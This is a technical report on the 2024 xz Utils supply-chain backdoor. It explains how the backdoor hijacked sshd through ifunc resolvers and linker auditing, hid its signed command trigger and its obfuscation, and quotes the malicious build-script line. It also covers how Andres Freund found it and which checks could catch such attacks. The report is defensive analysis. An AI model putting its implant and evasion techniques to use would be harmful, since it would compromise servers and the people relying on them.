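The backdoor targeted sshd, the OpenSSH server program that accepts remote logins. OpenSSH itself doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions had modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when sshd was ready. They did this through the libsystemd library, which used liblzma. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this modification, so their sshd never loaded the backdoor.

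All the libraries that a program loads share its memory, so code in any of them can interfere with the rest. OpenSSH and xz were connected only in the distributions' own packages, so an auditor who read every line would have found no mention of xz in OpenSSH and nothing about logins in xz's C code.

The backdoor relied on libsystemd loading liblzma automatically. On 29 February 2024 a developer proposed ending this, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox reports a suggestion that this may have hurried the attacker. The proposal can't explain the timing of version 5.6.0, released five days earlier, but developers had already mentioned the idea in late January.

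### Code that runs before the program starts

Once sshd loaded liblzma, the attacker still needed a way to run the malicious code. Library functions normally run only when something calls them, and sshd had no reason to compress anything. The attacker got around this with a feature called ifunc, short for "indirect function".

Liblzma calculates checksums to detect damaged data, and newer processors have special instructions that make this faster. With ifunc, a library can contain two versions of a function, and a small function called a resolver chooses between them when the library loads. In xz, the resolver checks which instructions the processor supports and returns the address of the right version. Securelist's *XZ backdoor story* explains that the attacker took over this check by replacing the call to the standard function `__get_cpuid` with a call to `_get_cpuid`. The backdoor supplies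 this second function, whose name has one fewer underscore.

Someone called Hans Jansen contributed ifunc support in June 2023, and Collin reworked the patches before accepting them. A reviewer would have found nothing malicious in them, since they did make xz slightly faster. Cox is suspicious because Jansen has no other presence on the internet and returned in 2024 to promote the backdoored version. Przymus and Durieux consider it an open question whether the patches were part of the attack.

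In July 2023 Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, to switch off ifunc when testing xz. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an automatic check labelled the request ready to accept because Jia Tan had become the project's OSS-Fuzz contact in March, with Collin's approval, and the request was soon accepted. Jia Tan said ifunc didn't work with one of the service's memory checkers. Such incompatibilities exist, and Cox allows that the request may have been innocent.

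A resolver was useful to the attacker because it runs while a program is starting. A program like sshd keeps a table of addresses for the functions it uses from separate libraries, and a component called the dynamic linker fills in the table at startup. Anyone who can change a function's address in the table can divert every call to that function without changing the program's own code.

To prevent this, the distributions build sshd so that the dynamic linker fills in the whole table at the start and then makes it read-only. But the linker has to run the resolvers while it is still looking up addresses, before it locks the table. This measure therefore guaranteed that the attacker's code would run while the table could still be changed. The build script made sure liblzma had the same early-lookup setting.

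### Diverting one function

Liblzma has two resolvers, one for each of two checksum functions, so sshd called the attacker's `_get_cpuid` twice. The first time, the function only counted the call and returned a normal answer. The second time, it checked the environment it was running in. Freund observed that the backdoor became active only if the program's name was `/usr/sbin/sshd` and neither certain debugging settings nor `TERM`, which describes the user's terminal, were set. When Freund first started sshd by hand, it ran at normal speed. Securelist also found a setting with a long, random-looking name that turned the backdoor off.

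If these checks passed, the backdoor searched for the functions it needed, which took long enough to cause the slow logins that Freund noticed. But the dynamic linker processes liblzma before sshd, so the table entry that the attacker wanted to change had no address in it yet.

The linker has an auditing feature that can notify other code each time it looks up a function. The backdoor registered for these notifications and waited for the lookup of `RSA_public_decrypt`. When that lookup happened, the backdoor put the address of its own code in the table and cancelled the notifications. The linker then finished its work and locked the table with that address still in it.

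### A key that only the attacker has

RSA is a common method for making digital signatures. A user who logs in with an RSA key sends the server a public key and a signature, and sshd calls `RSA_public_decrypt` to check the signature against the key. sshd has to process the key before it authenticates the user, so the attacker's code could run before anyone had logged in.

An RSA public key consists mainly of one very large number, *N*, normally the product of two secret prime numbers. The attacker used *N* as an envelope. According to Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, the backdoor reads three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, from the start of *N* and calculates

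*a* × *b* + *c*.

The result must be 0, 1, 2 or 3. An ordinary key almost always gives a larger result, in which case the backdoor passes the login to the genuine function. Legitimate users could therefore log in as before, apart from the delay.

If the result is in that range, the backdoor decrypts the rest of *N* and looks for a second signature, made with a different method called Ed448. It checks this signature against the attacker's public key, which is built into the backdoor. Only the attacker has the matching private key needed to produce a valid signature. The signed data must also include a fingerprint of the server's own key, so someone who recorded the attacker's message to one server could not reuse it on another.

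The number from 0 to 3 determines what the backdoor does next. With 0 or 1, it prepares sshd to let the attacker log in, optionally with any username and password. With 2, it runs a command contained in the message, as root if the attacker chooses. With 3, it ends the session. The backdoor can also suppress sshd's log entries and replace a record of a successful login with one of a failed attempt.

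Anyone who reads the code of the login program at the start of this report can see the secret password and use it. But an investigator who fully reverse-engineers the xz backdoor finds only the attacker's public key, which can check a signature but not make one. Testing wouldn't reveal the trigger either, because random inputs would realistically never include a valid signature, however many were tried. Requiring a signature made with the attacker's private key would also keep rival intruders from using the backdoor to enter the same servers.

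Even the public key was hard to find. An Ed448 public key is 456 bits long, and Securelist found that the attacker had spread it over 456 machine instructions, one bit in each. Intel-type processors have two ways to encode an instruction that copies a value between registers, which are small storage places in the processor. Both encodings do the same thing and look the same in a listing of the program, so the choice between them can carry a 0 or a 1. The backdoor rebuilt the key by scanning its own code.

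The backdoor also hid its other text. Analysts often begin by searching a compiled file for readable words, and a term such as "ssh" inside a compression library would have been a strong clue. The backdoor recognised words by following them letter by letter through a compact table, so the words did not appear in the file. It also disguised some of its searches for functions as routine memory requests, made through one of liblzma's own functions. The "size" of the requested memory was a code number for the function to find.

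### Repairs in version 5.6.1

The backdoor in version 5.6.0, published on 24 February 2024, relied on the program's memory being arranged in a certain way. When it wasn't, the backdoor caused crashes and errors in Valgrind, a memory-checking tool. To fix this, the attacker had to change test files that nobody would normally have a reason to change.

On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. The real fix came the next day, in new versions of the two test files. Jia Tan said that the originals had contained random data generated on a single machine, and that the new ones used a constant seed, a fixed starting value for the random numbers, to make the files easier to reproduce. A seed is no use without the program that uses it, so a reviewer could have asked for that program, even though the explanation sounds like good practice.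 Collin now wants such a program for some related tests, which he has kept in case someone adds "proper files along with a generator program".

Jia Tan published version 5.6.1 the same day. Cox compared the scripts in the two versions and found that the attacker had prepared for further changes. The new script searched the test directory for a file containing two particular sequences of characters, and would have unpacked and run whatever lay between them. No such file existed yet, but the attacker could have added one later as another test, without making up a reason to replace the old files again. Schleifer noticed that this search came before the checks on the type of build, so later additions might not have been limited to Debian-style and Red Hat-style packages.

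The other changes were smaller. Freund found that the names of the backdoor's functions were missing from the finished library, which gave analysts less information. The attacker also added a test that was meant to stop the short script on any system other than Linux, and repeated it five times in a row. A similar test in the long script had no effect because the attacker had left out the spaces that the shell requires around an equals sign and the mistake had gone unnoticed.

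The backdoor could reach servers only if distributions adopted the new version. Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer about it on 27 February. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to move to 5.6.1, and several other unknown people wrote to support the request, much as Kumar and Ens had done two years earlier. Jia Tan made a similar request to Ubuntu on 28 March. By then, the affected versions were mostly limited to test and pre-release editions.

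### One dot

Most of this would have scored badly in the Underhanded C Contest, because nobody could pass off a scrambled program inside a test file as a beginner's mistake. But one of Jia Tan's changes, a single full stop in readable code in the repository, could pass as a mistake.

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up some of its own access to files and other resources. The `xz` command uses it as a sandbox, so that a malicious compressed file that exploits a bug in `xz` can do less damage. Before including this protection, the build has to find out whether the system supports it. The old test looked only for a file named `landlock.h`. In a commit dated 26 February 2024, Jia Tan pointed out, correctly, that a system could have this file and still lack the functions that Landlock needs. The new test tried to compile a short C program that mentioned those functions. This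 is part of the change as a reviewer would have seen it, with a plus sign marking each added line:

```diff
+#include <sys/prctl.h>
+.
```

The dot is not valid C, so the program never compiles. Even without the dot, it wouldn't compile on the many systems that lack Landlock, so the build treats a failure to compile as a sign that Landlock is unavailable. It then leaves out the sandbox without a warning, unless the person building xz has specifically required it.

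Accounts differ on where the dot was. Cox's timeline puts it in the configure script, where it would have affected most distributions. But the commit changed the Landlock test for both the configure script and CMake, another tool for building xz. The copy of the change posted in reply to Freund has the dot in `CMakeLists.txt`, CMake's build file, and Collin's patch *CMake* (2024) removed it from there. The person who posted the change could not reproduce the fault with the usual configure script and knew of no distribution that built xz with CMake. The dot was also present only in version 5.6.1, so it probably disabled very few sandboxes, if any.

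The dot's purpose is also unclear. Landlock restricts the `xz` command, not liblzma, so the dot did not help the backdoor in sshd. Cox thinks the attacker was preparing for something else.

The dot was easy to miss because it was alone on its line, next to the diff's plus sign, and could be mistaken for a speck on the screen. David Andersen admitted missing it in the diff despite being "primed to look for something evil". The repository lists Collin, who knew the code best, as the committer of the change. Cox thought it more likely that Collin had overlooked the dot than that someone had forged his name, and Collin's own review found no sign of forgery.

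The dot could also be explained as an accident, since anyone can hit a key by mistake. In a project with no other signs of trouble, a developer would have just deleted it, but Collin's patch called the test "sabotaged". The backdoor had been public for two days when Loganaden Velvindron traced the dot to Jia Tan in a message following Freund's report. By then, Jia Tan's name was enough to make an accident hard to believe.

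Collin then had to search two years of Jia Tan's work for anything similar. He noted "It really is just space change, no dots" beside a November 2023 commit that was described as changing only spacing.

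## March 2024: how the xz Utils backdoor was found

Andres Freund, who found the backdoor, is a Microsoft programmer who specialises in the performance of PostgreSQL, an open-source database. In March 2024 he was testing whether a colleague's change, which sped up reading from disk, slowed the database down when the data was already in memory. He was looking for a slowdown of only 1 or 2%, and repeated runs of the same test varied too much to show it clearly. He checked whether another program was disturbing the measurements, and saw that the login server, sshd, was using a surprising amount of processor time.

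Freund was already investigating when he measured the half-second delay in logins, he explained in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024). In the popular version of the story, he began investigating because he noticed the delay in his own logins. He corrected this on the day he announced the backdoor, in a comment on the Linux news site LWN, *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024). "I didn't even notice it during logging in with ssh or such," he wrote. He had been investigating for a few days when he announced the backdoor on 29 March, which The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* mistakenly gives as the day he noticed the problem.

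### A busy program on an idle machine

Freund's machine was reachable from the internet, and automated scanners constantly try to log in to such machines with guessed usernames. He expected those attempts, and because he had switched off password logins, he also expected sshd to refuse each one almost immediately. Instead, each attempt caused a burst of activity lasting half a second or more.

Several details of the set-up made the bursts visible. The machine had no graphical interface and was otherwise idle, whereas on a desktop computer a web browser would have hidden them. Freund had switched off the feature that briefly speeds up the processor under load, to make his measurements more repeatable, and this made each burst longer. He told Oxide and Friends (2024), a podcast about computer engineering, that if he had allowed password logins, he could plausibly have attributed the processor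 time to encryption. Even with this set-up, he saw the bursts more than once over several hours before he looked into them.

Freund began with a profiler, which interrupts a running program many times a second, records which instruction it has reached, and totals the results for each function. The profiler showed that much of the time was spent in liblzma, although sshd has no reason to compress anything when it refuses a login. The profiler also couldn't identify the functions responsible. It looks up names in a symbol table, which lists a library's functions and their addresses. Names can be missing for innocent reasons, such as when the user hasn't installed the debugging information or when a program generates code as it runs. Freund considered these explanations, and neither fit.

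The result seemed familiar, though at first he couldn't remember why. About a month earlier, Valgrind had reported a strange memory error during automated tests of PostgreSQL. A saved record of the commands he had typed then helped him realise that the old error and the new profile pointed to the same code. He doubts he would have pursued the matter without that earlier warning.

### Half a second before the program starts

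Freund wrote a script to attach a debugger to each new sshd process during the burst. A debugger stops a program and lists the chain of function calls that led to that point. The chain should have led back to `main`, the function where a C program's own code begins. Instead, the debugger showed unknown functions and sometimes could not trace the chain. The process was using all this time before it reached `main`, while the dynamic linker was still loading libraries. That might be normal for a very large program such as LibreOffice, but sshd's libraries are fairly small.

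Freund then stepped through the code one instruction at a time. He found that `_get_cpuid`, whose name suggests it only checks which features the processor has, was doing far more.

When he started sshd from a terminal, the problem disappeared, because the backdoor checked its surroundings before acting. The half second now became useful. Freund could tell whether the backdoor was active by timing a command, without attaching a debugger that might disturb it. He eventually needed only `sshd -h`, which displays a help text and exits. In his announcement, Freund gave these times:

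| Command | Normal | Backdoor active |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to log in as a user who does not exist | 0.299 seconds | 0.807 seconds |
| `sshd -h` | about 0.01 seconds | about 0.5 seconds |

The program that requested the login used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the extra half second came from the server.

Freund used a processor trace to find out what the SSH server (sshd) was doing. Some Intel processors can record the path a program takes through its code while barely slowing it down. Freund, who had used this feature only a handful of times before, traced sshd with the backdoor active and inactive, found where the two paths diverged, and set a debugger to stop just before that point. An ordinary profiler takes samples and would have missed too much, and a debugger alone was unreliable because the backdoor detected some debugging tools.

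The slow step was a search through symbol tables for the addresses of functions in sshd and its libraries. A normal program would compare each name with a string such as `RSA_public_decrypt`, but the backdoor checked names letter by letter against the table that kept such strings out of its file. Each letter took several processor cycles, and the backdoor repeated the process for the names in every library it searched. Freund found that the processor spent almost all of this time executing instructions, with little waiting for memory, and that the backdoor was not doing any computationally intensive cryptography at this stage.

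In April, Jacob Bachmeyer asked on a security mailing list why sshd was slow to refuse a non-existent user if the backdoor had replaced only a function that checks signatures. sshd should have no reason to call that function for such a user. Freund replied in *xz backdoor prevention using hosts.deny* (2024) that the delay came from the preparations the backdoor made each time sshd started, not from the replaced function. sshd starts a fresh copy of itself for every connection, so the backdoor repeated the whole search each time a scanner connected and guessed a username.

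### Two copies of the same source code

Freund still had to find out where the bad code came from. He first built xz from an archive that GitHub generates automatically from the repository, and got a clean library. The source code in Debian's package contained the problem, so he suspected Debian and started writing a report only for its developers.

The build confused him for a while because compiling too many files at once sometimes left the backdoor out. But he noticed that the build was compiling one file more than once and replacing the result with a different one, about 50 kilobytes larger. Compilers normally produce almost identical output from identical input, so he took this as a clear sign that something was wrong. He then had the build tool print its commands without running them, which led him to the lines the attacker had added to the Makefile.

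Finally, he found the same additions in the release tarball from xz's own developers, which showed that Debian had not introduced them. He needed to know where the files came from because the repository lacked the code that activated the backdoor.

Andres Freund told the podcast Oxide and Friends that he grew suspicious early on partly because he mistakenly believed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two new test files.

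The suspicious changes had appeared over several weeks, and the person who made them had discussed the supposed fixes on various mailing lists. Freund therefore thought it more likely that this person was involved than that someone had broken into their computer. Either way, he could not safely follow the normal practice of reporting the flaw to the project's security contact, who was Jia Tan. On 28 March, he instead told Debian and a private mailing list for Linux distributions, and he published his findings the next day.

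### Who worked out what the backdoor did

When Freund sent his private report, he did not yet know that the backdoor redirected any function. By the time he published, he had seen that sshd ran the backdoor's code when checking an RSA signature, before the user had logged in. He wrote that this probably gave the attacker some form of access or a way to run commands, but he had not worked out what the code was checking for. He later said that finding that one redirected function had taken all his skills, and that reverse engineering the obfuscated code was far beyond them.

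Freund noticed the problem, found its source and correctly judged that it was deliberate. Other people did most of the work of explaining the code, but users did not need that explanation to protect themselves. The code had been secretly inserted into the login process, which was reason enough to remove it, and users could do that by returning to an older version of xz.

Some people had begun working on the backdoor before Freund announced it. Freund thanked Florian Weimer for isolating the injected code and Vegard Nossum for writing a script that checks whether a computer has the bad library. Others gave private advice on the wording of the announcement. Freund apologised that afternoon for not crediting them more clearly, and blamed nervousness and "having had only a single coffee". Gynvael Coldwind published *xz/liblzma* (2024) the next day. *xz/liblzma* explains the scripts that injected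 the backdoor, but not the compiled backdoor itself, which Coldwind considered the most interesting part.

The main function of the compiled code also became public on 30 March, about 28 hours after the announcement. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had been watching a group of people reverse-engineer it and published their preliminary findings with their permission. According to these findings, the backdoor could run commands sent by the attacker, and nobody without the attacker's key could use it. Alexander Patrakov then copied Valsorda's text into a reply to Freund. The dates on the mailing list show that the discovery took much less time than the three or four days Freund remembered in his interview on 8 April.

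The finding removed one of Freund's main worries, that criminals would read his announcement, work out how to use the backdoor, and attack every affected server. Because of this fear, he had given the distributions a short time to prepare before he published, and some people complained that even this was too long. The preliminary analysis described the backdoor as a way to run commands but not to log in. A week later, another analyst showed that it could do both.

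### How much security expertise it took

Freund has said that he is neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, which is the best evidence that finding the backdoor took no special knowledge of attacks. Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft, supported this in their joint interview for The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, saying he was "pretty sure" that most malware researchers looking at the same thing would not have figured out what was going on. He was praising a colleague, and nobody has tested the claim, but it is plausible because malware researchers usually start with a file that someone already suspects, whereas Freund started with a program that was using slightly too much processor time.

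Freund had worked on PostgreSQL for about 15 years and had done some work on the Linux kernel and on libraries. He knew roughly what happens before a program reaches `main`, what a symbol table is for, and why the linker makes its table of function addresses read-only. Exploit writers need this knowledge too, because changing an address in that table is a way to take control of a program. Freund also recognised that a function that runs before the table becomes read-only could be dangerous.

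He had learned most of this to make programs faster, but he had to learn some of it during the investigation. For example, he took a while to work out where in the loading process the delay occurred, because he did not know that part well.

Freund therefore didn't need exploit knowledge, in the sense of knowing how to turn a flaw into control of a machine, because the attacker had already done that work. But not everyone who noticed the delay could have found the cause. Tracing it to its source required a good understanding of how Linux loads programs, and it took reverse engineers to explain the compiled code.

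That understanding was not enough. When Valgrind reported the memory error in February, Freund tried to find the cause but couldn't work through the convoluted build system in the time he had before a trip. He told Valgrind to ignore the error and hoped that a new version of xz would fix it. "With the same set of skills, I didn't find it the first time," he said. He later thought Valgrind's report had contained enough information to find the problem.

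### An error report and a false fix

Nathan Scott also saw the error that Freund had seen. On 4 March, he told the developers of Fedora, a distribution sponsored by Red Hat, that about 130 of roughly 1,000 tests had begun to fail in Performance Co-Pilot, a set of tools for monitoring computers. Scott noted in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024) that the failures had begun shortly after a new version of liblzma appeared.

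Valgrind runs a program on a simulated processor and checks every use of memory. It reported that liblzma was writing to memory it should not have written to. Freund thinks this happened because a compiler setting had changed the memory layout the backdoor relied on. The setting makes programs keep frame pointers, which mark where each function's working memory begins and make profiling easier. Freund was using them in his tests, and Fedora had recently made them standard.

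Richard Jones, the Fedora developer whom Jia Tan had been emailing about the new version, first ran Valgrind on some of xz's own tests and saw no error. Later that day he reproduced it using a program that does nothing:

```c
int main(){return 0;}
```

When he linked this program with liblzma, Valgrind reported 112 errors and listed `_get_cpuid`, the backdoor's entry point. The function's name was now in a public bug report, 25 days before Freund's announcement. Nobody asked why a function for identifying the processor would write to memory in that way.

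Jones found that the errors went away if he built xz without ifunc, the feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function, and Scott confirmed the next day that the tests were passing again. According to *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort* (Bachmeyer, 2024), the malicious build scripts did nothing when ifunc was switched off. Although Jones didn't know it, his sensible temporary fix would therefore also have kept the backdoor out of packages built this way.

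It also made an innocent explanation more convincing, since the trouble now seemed to come from ifunc. On 9 March, Jones recorded that Jia Tan's supposed fix, included in version 5.6.1, had solved the problem, and Fedora closed the report. The new version did stop the errors, but because Jia Tan had also replaced the two test files containing the backdoor. Upgrading and rerunning the tests would therefore have seemed to confirm the false explanation. A proper test would have been to add only the supposed fix to the old version, and the errors would probably have continued.

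After the announcement, Mark Wielaard looked up the supposed fix and thought it sounded "somewhat plausible". He doubted he would have recognised it as suspicious, but thought he should have, because there was no good reason for the fault to appear only under Valgrind. But Valgrind has a known problem with ifunc, so blaming Valgrind would not have been unreasonable.

### Crashes with an innocent cause

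Another fault in version 5.6.0, unrelated to the backdoor, appeared even earlier. Users of the Gentoo distribution began to see crashes on 24 February, the day of the release. Two days later, Sam James, a Gentoo developer, reported the problem to the gcc compiler's developers in *xz-utils segfaults when built with -fprofile-generate* (sjames, 2024). The crashes happened only with a particular combination of compiler settings, one of which adds counters that record how often each part of a program runs. They occurred inside one of liblzma's two resolvers, the functions that the attacker tampered with on other systems.

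In this case the compiler was at fault. The counters used a kind of memory that the linker has not yet prepared when it runs the resolvers. Jia Tan helped establish this by reducing the crash to a tiny example, for which James thanked him. The example crashed without any code from xz, so xz could not be the cause. Jones's tiny program, by contrast, pointed to liblzma, because it did nothing except load that library and still produced errors.

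According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan added two genuine fixes for ifunc problems to xz on 5 March, three days before the false fix. The real fault probably helped to hide the other fault, because by then everyone involved had good reason to believe that ifunc caused problems.

On 2 April, after Freund's announcement, another gcc developer mistakenly suggested that the backdoor might have caused the Gentoo crashes and wondered whether the compiler still needed a change. James pointed to the tiny example, and the developers fixed the compiler the next day.

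An unexpected error or delay exposes hidden code only if someone keeps looking after hearing a reasonable explanation. Fedora's developers had a working fix, an explanation from the person who seemed to know the code best, and other work to do. Freund had also accepted an unexplained error in February. In March he gave up and resumed several times, and made much of his progress on a day when he happened to have no meetings. Most people this persistent will find only an ordinary bug, as the gcc developers did.

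### Why the backdoor was slow

Bachmeyer thought that the compiled backdoor looked like Windows malware adapted for Linux, and that flaws in the adapted parts caused the delay that exposed it. Alternatively, he suggested, Linux may load programs so much faster than Windows that a delay nobody would notice on Windows stood out. He had not helped analyze the compiled code and was relying on other people's reports.

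Freund instead suspected that skilled people had developed the techniques and that less experienced colleagues had then overused them. When the backdoor started, it looked up a long list of names, many of which it did not need yet. It could have looked up only the essential ones and left the rest until someone connected. Freund guessed that this would have reduced the delay to some tens of milliseconds. He said he probably would not have noticed anything if the backdoor had used less obfuscation.

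Both theories about the authors are speculation, but the delay was clearly avoidable. Freund wavered on how long the slow version could have stayed hidden, but he did not think it would have been years. He was much less confident about a later version that took only a few milliseconds, and thought it would most likely have been found by someone investigating an actual break-in.

The backdoor had to do so much work at startup because the distributions had set sshd to lock its table of function addresses before the program began. This meant the backdoor had to make its change while the linker was still running. Freund had been sceptical of such measures because they slow every program slightly and a determined attacker can get around them. Finding the backdoor improved his opinion of them, because working around them makes an attacker more likely to do something that people notice.

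## 2024 to 2026: what would have caught xz earlier, and how later attacks came to light

Within hours of Freund's announcement on 29 March 2024, Debian's developers were discussing how to prevent similar attacks. The backdoored library could be built from xz's release tarball but not from the files in its repository alone. Russo (2024), in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, therefore proposed that Debian move away from tarballs. Its packagers, who turn a project's release into a Debian package, would start from the project's repository in git, the usual system for recording changes. They would delete any files the project had generated, regenerate them, and use a tool to check the result against the repository.

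Russo argued that people are used to questioning an odd commit, even one by a project's main developer. Russo usually compared the tarball with the repository before packaging, and had assumed that other packagers had tools for this.

Guillem Jover, who works on Debian's package manager, replied that most of the backdoor had been in the repository all along, inside the test files, and that only the code that extracted and activated it was missing. Jover added that developers planning a long-term attack can also hide harmful code in ordinary commits, and pointed to the Underhanded C Contest.

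### "For everybody to see"

The argument intensified in April, when a developer called kpcyrd presented a new tool for checking where Debian's source archives come from. Debian preferred tarballs signed by the original project, but kpcyrd thought such signatures were overrated because what is in the code matters more than who supplied it. Adrian Bunk answered that Debian could not realistically defend itself against a project's own developers. He said the attacker could just as well have put the missing code in git, so a security tool that only caught code missing from git was "snake oil".

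kpcyrd thought that forcing a future Jia Tan to commit the backdoor to git, "for everybody to see", would still be a win. Bunk then posted the whole altered `build-to-host.m4` and asked whether kpcyrd could find and describe the malicious part without looking up anyone else's explanation, and whether kpcyrd would have found it without knowing that something was hidden there.

This is the line that starts the attack:

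```sh
gl_am_configmake=`grep -aErls "#{4}[[:alnum:]]{5}#{4}$" $srcdir/ 2>/dev/null`
```

The command searches every file in the package for a line ending in four `#` signs, five letters or digits, and four more `#` signs. A programmer who knows `grep` can work that out and see that it doesn't fit the comment above, which mentions settings from Automake. But they would have to run the command to learn that it finds a corrupt test file. Few people would do that for a routine build file, so the answer to Bunk's second question is probably no for almost everyone.

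Russ Allbery, another Debian developer, took a position between the two. The attacker had chosen to keep this code out of the repository, which suggests that committing it would have been riskier. But many projects have only one active developer, so there may be nobody else to read the commits, and Allbery was far from confident that he could tell valid code from malicious code in such files. Russo conceded that a commit changing that line might well have gone unnoticed. A repository's owner can also rewrite its history, and Debian could detect that only by keeping its own copies.

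Another argument for git doesn't depend on anyone reading the code. Replying to Vincent Bernat, who doubted that git would have prevented the attack, a developer pointed out that more programmers now build and test software from the repository than from the tarball. If the whole backdoor had been in git, more people might have run it and noticed its errors and delays. Since a delay exposed the xz backdoor, this may be the best reason to keep everything in the repository.

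Some of the disagreement was about what "source code" means. McVittie (2024), in *New supply-chain security tool*, thought that some developers were discussing which files Debian should publish, while others were discussing whether it should publish a project's entire history. Deleting generated files would leave less to review, but adding the full history would greatly increase the work of checking licences, which was already a bottleneck.

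### Comparing the tarball with the repository

Jover's practical objection to Russo's comparison was that it would always show many harmless differences. Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen (2025) later gave an example in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?*, which lists what the tarball of xz 5.8.1, a clean release, contains that the repository does not. The listed files add more than 80,000 lines in total, including 26,434 in the `configure` script and 274 in the legitimate `build-to-host.m4`.

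A reviewer can reduce the work by comparing each added file with the standard copy it is supposed to be. For the altered file, that leaves one changed line and 27 new ones. A reviewer who knows the file's origin can see that those lines should not be there, even without understanding them.

Kekäläinen considered this an unreasonable amount of extra work for a packager. Debian's packages contain several legitimate versions of the file, numbered 3, 5a and 5b, so a difference from one standard copy proves little. But a program could keep a list of every published version and report any file that matches none of them. That would have flagged the attacker's version 30 immediately. An LWN reader described a similar habit of regenerating any generated code submitted to a repository and reading only the differences.

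Regenerating the build files without such a comparison would not have helped, because Debian did regenerate them when it built the backdoored packages. According to Jover, the standard tools did not replace the altered file because it belonged to a collection that xz doesn't use. The new `configure` script that Debian generated therefore contained the attacker's code.

Kekäläinen concluded that a diligent packager who followed the best current practices could not reasonably have noticed anything. A very experienced user of the build tools might have found the version number 30 suspiciously high. Another xz developer might have wondered why Jia Tan added test files without any code to test them, but this is a weaker clue than it seems, because xz's test script automatically tries every file in the test file directory.

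The study also shows that Debian packages contain many harmless irregularities, which would make an attacker's hard to spot. About 93% of Debian's source packages have a repository on Debian's git server, but nothing guarantees that a repository matches what the packager uploaded. Kekäläinen compared the two for xz and found a different timestamp in the list of changes, apparently an innocent slip. In other packages, the maintainers had made the "original" tarball by hand because that was easier than fixing the automatic download.

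Switching to repositories would be a large change. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on, and found that only 10 used the archive that a hosting site generates automatically from the repository. They could not establish the exact origin of nine. They also recommended that projects store the commands that create test files instead of the finished files. This would have dealt with the part of the backdoor that was in git, which comparing the repository with the tarball would never reveal.

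### Building the library twice

Reproducible builds let independent people confirm that a program came from a given set of source files, but not that those files are safe. As Lins and colleagues noted, a reproducible build from a tampered tarball is no protection, since everyone who repeats it gets the same backdoor.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposed building xz from both the release tarball and the repository, then comparing the two libraries byte by byte. NixOS, the Linux distribution Malka works on, usually builds from the automatic archive of the repository, but it builds xz from the tarball because building from the repository requires autoconf, which itself requires xz. The second build would therefore happen once autoconf is available.

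Malka found that the two libraries were identical for a clean version and also for the backdoored version. The attacker's script ran only in builds that looked like Debian or Red Hat packaging, so it did not run on NixOS. When Malka set a variable that Red Hat's packaging tools normally set, the library built from the tarball grew to 258 kilobytes, while the other was 210 kilobytes.

This check would not have caught the backdoor on NixOS, and Malka admits in a footnote that the title is "a little bit catchy". It would have had a much better chance on Debian or Fedora, where the attacker wanted the script to run. The person running the check doesn't need to know about C or attacks, only that two files should match. Working out why they differ takes more skill, but a distribution could hold back the update in the meantime.

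The method depends on builds that are otherwise repeatable. Malka rebuilt the basic set of NixOS packages from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. The xz package was reproducible every time, but for 12 of the dates one or two other packages were not. Bunk's objection also applies. If Jia Tan had committed the activating code to git, both builds would have contained the backdoor and the comparison would have passed.

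### Scanning the finished library

Three days after Freund's announcement, the security company Binarly released a free scanner for compiled files. It looks for signs that someone has tampered with a resolver, the kind of function that the xz attacker took over. The scanner analyses files without running them, so the attacker's checks on program names and settings don't affect it. Binarly's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Puzzle* (2024) reports a false positive rate close to zero but gives no figures.

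Binarly also submitted files to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on each file. Quite a few of the products recognised the object file that Freund had published. Almost none recognised a Linux distribution's compiled copy of the backdoored library, because recompiling changes the bytes they search for. Binarly's approach should still work after recompiling and might catch another attacker who reused the technique. But its designers knew from xz that a resolver was worth checking. Before March 2024, someone would have needed enough knowledge of exploits to think of checking one.

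General-purpose malware scanners would probably not have caught the xz backdoor earlier. Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions and found only one distribution, Wolfi, that actively scanned its packages for malware. (Three of the researchers belonged to the company that maintains Wolfi.) The team then tested six open-source scanners on packages that included known malicious code and samples of their own. Most of the scanners produced many false positives and seldom detected real malware, and those with fewer false positives tended to miss too much malware.

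### Searching for the trigger

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Fuzzers normally check for crashes, which a well-written backdoor doesn't cause. ROSA, the tool mentioned at the start of this report, checks for unusual requests to the operating system instead. It determines which requests are usual for each input in two stages.

For the first minute, the tool collects inputs that take different paths through the program. It then fuzzes for hours, comparing each new input with the collected one that took the most similar path. If the program makes different kinds of requests when handling the two, the tool reports the new input for a person to check. In ProFTPD, a file server that attackers had backdoored, one reported input contained the command `HELP ACIDBITCHEZ` and made the server open a command line with full administrator rights.

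Modern fuzzers can find a fixed secret like `let_me_in` because they split the comparison into single characters. If the first character is right, the program gets one step further, so the fuzzer keeps that input and works on the next character. Finding all nine characters this way takes at most 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas guessing them all at once could take 256⁹, or nearly 5 × 10²¹.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on seven real backdoors and ten artificial ones. A researcher who had not worked on the tool planted nine of the artificial ones without telling its developers how they worked, and the tenth was the developers' own `let_me_in` example. ROSA found all 17 at least once, taking an hour and a half on average, and succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs. A person had to check about seven suspicious inputs per run. Stringer, the only competing tool the team could get to work,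 found four of the 17 and produced 44 times as many false positives.

The ROSA tests left out xz because its trigger needs the attacker's signature, and a nearly correct signature gets a fuzzer no closer than a random one. ROSA is a promising way to find hidden passwords and commands, which triggered most of the real backdoors in the tests, but it would not have found the xz backdoor.

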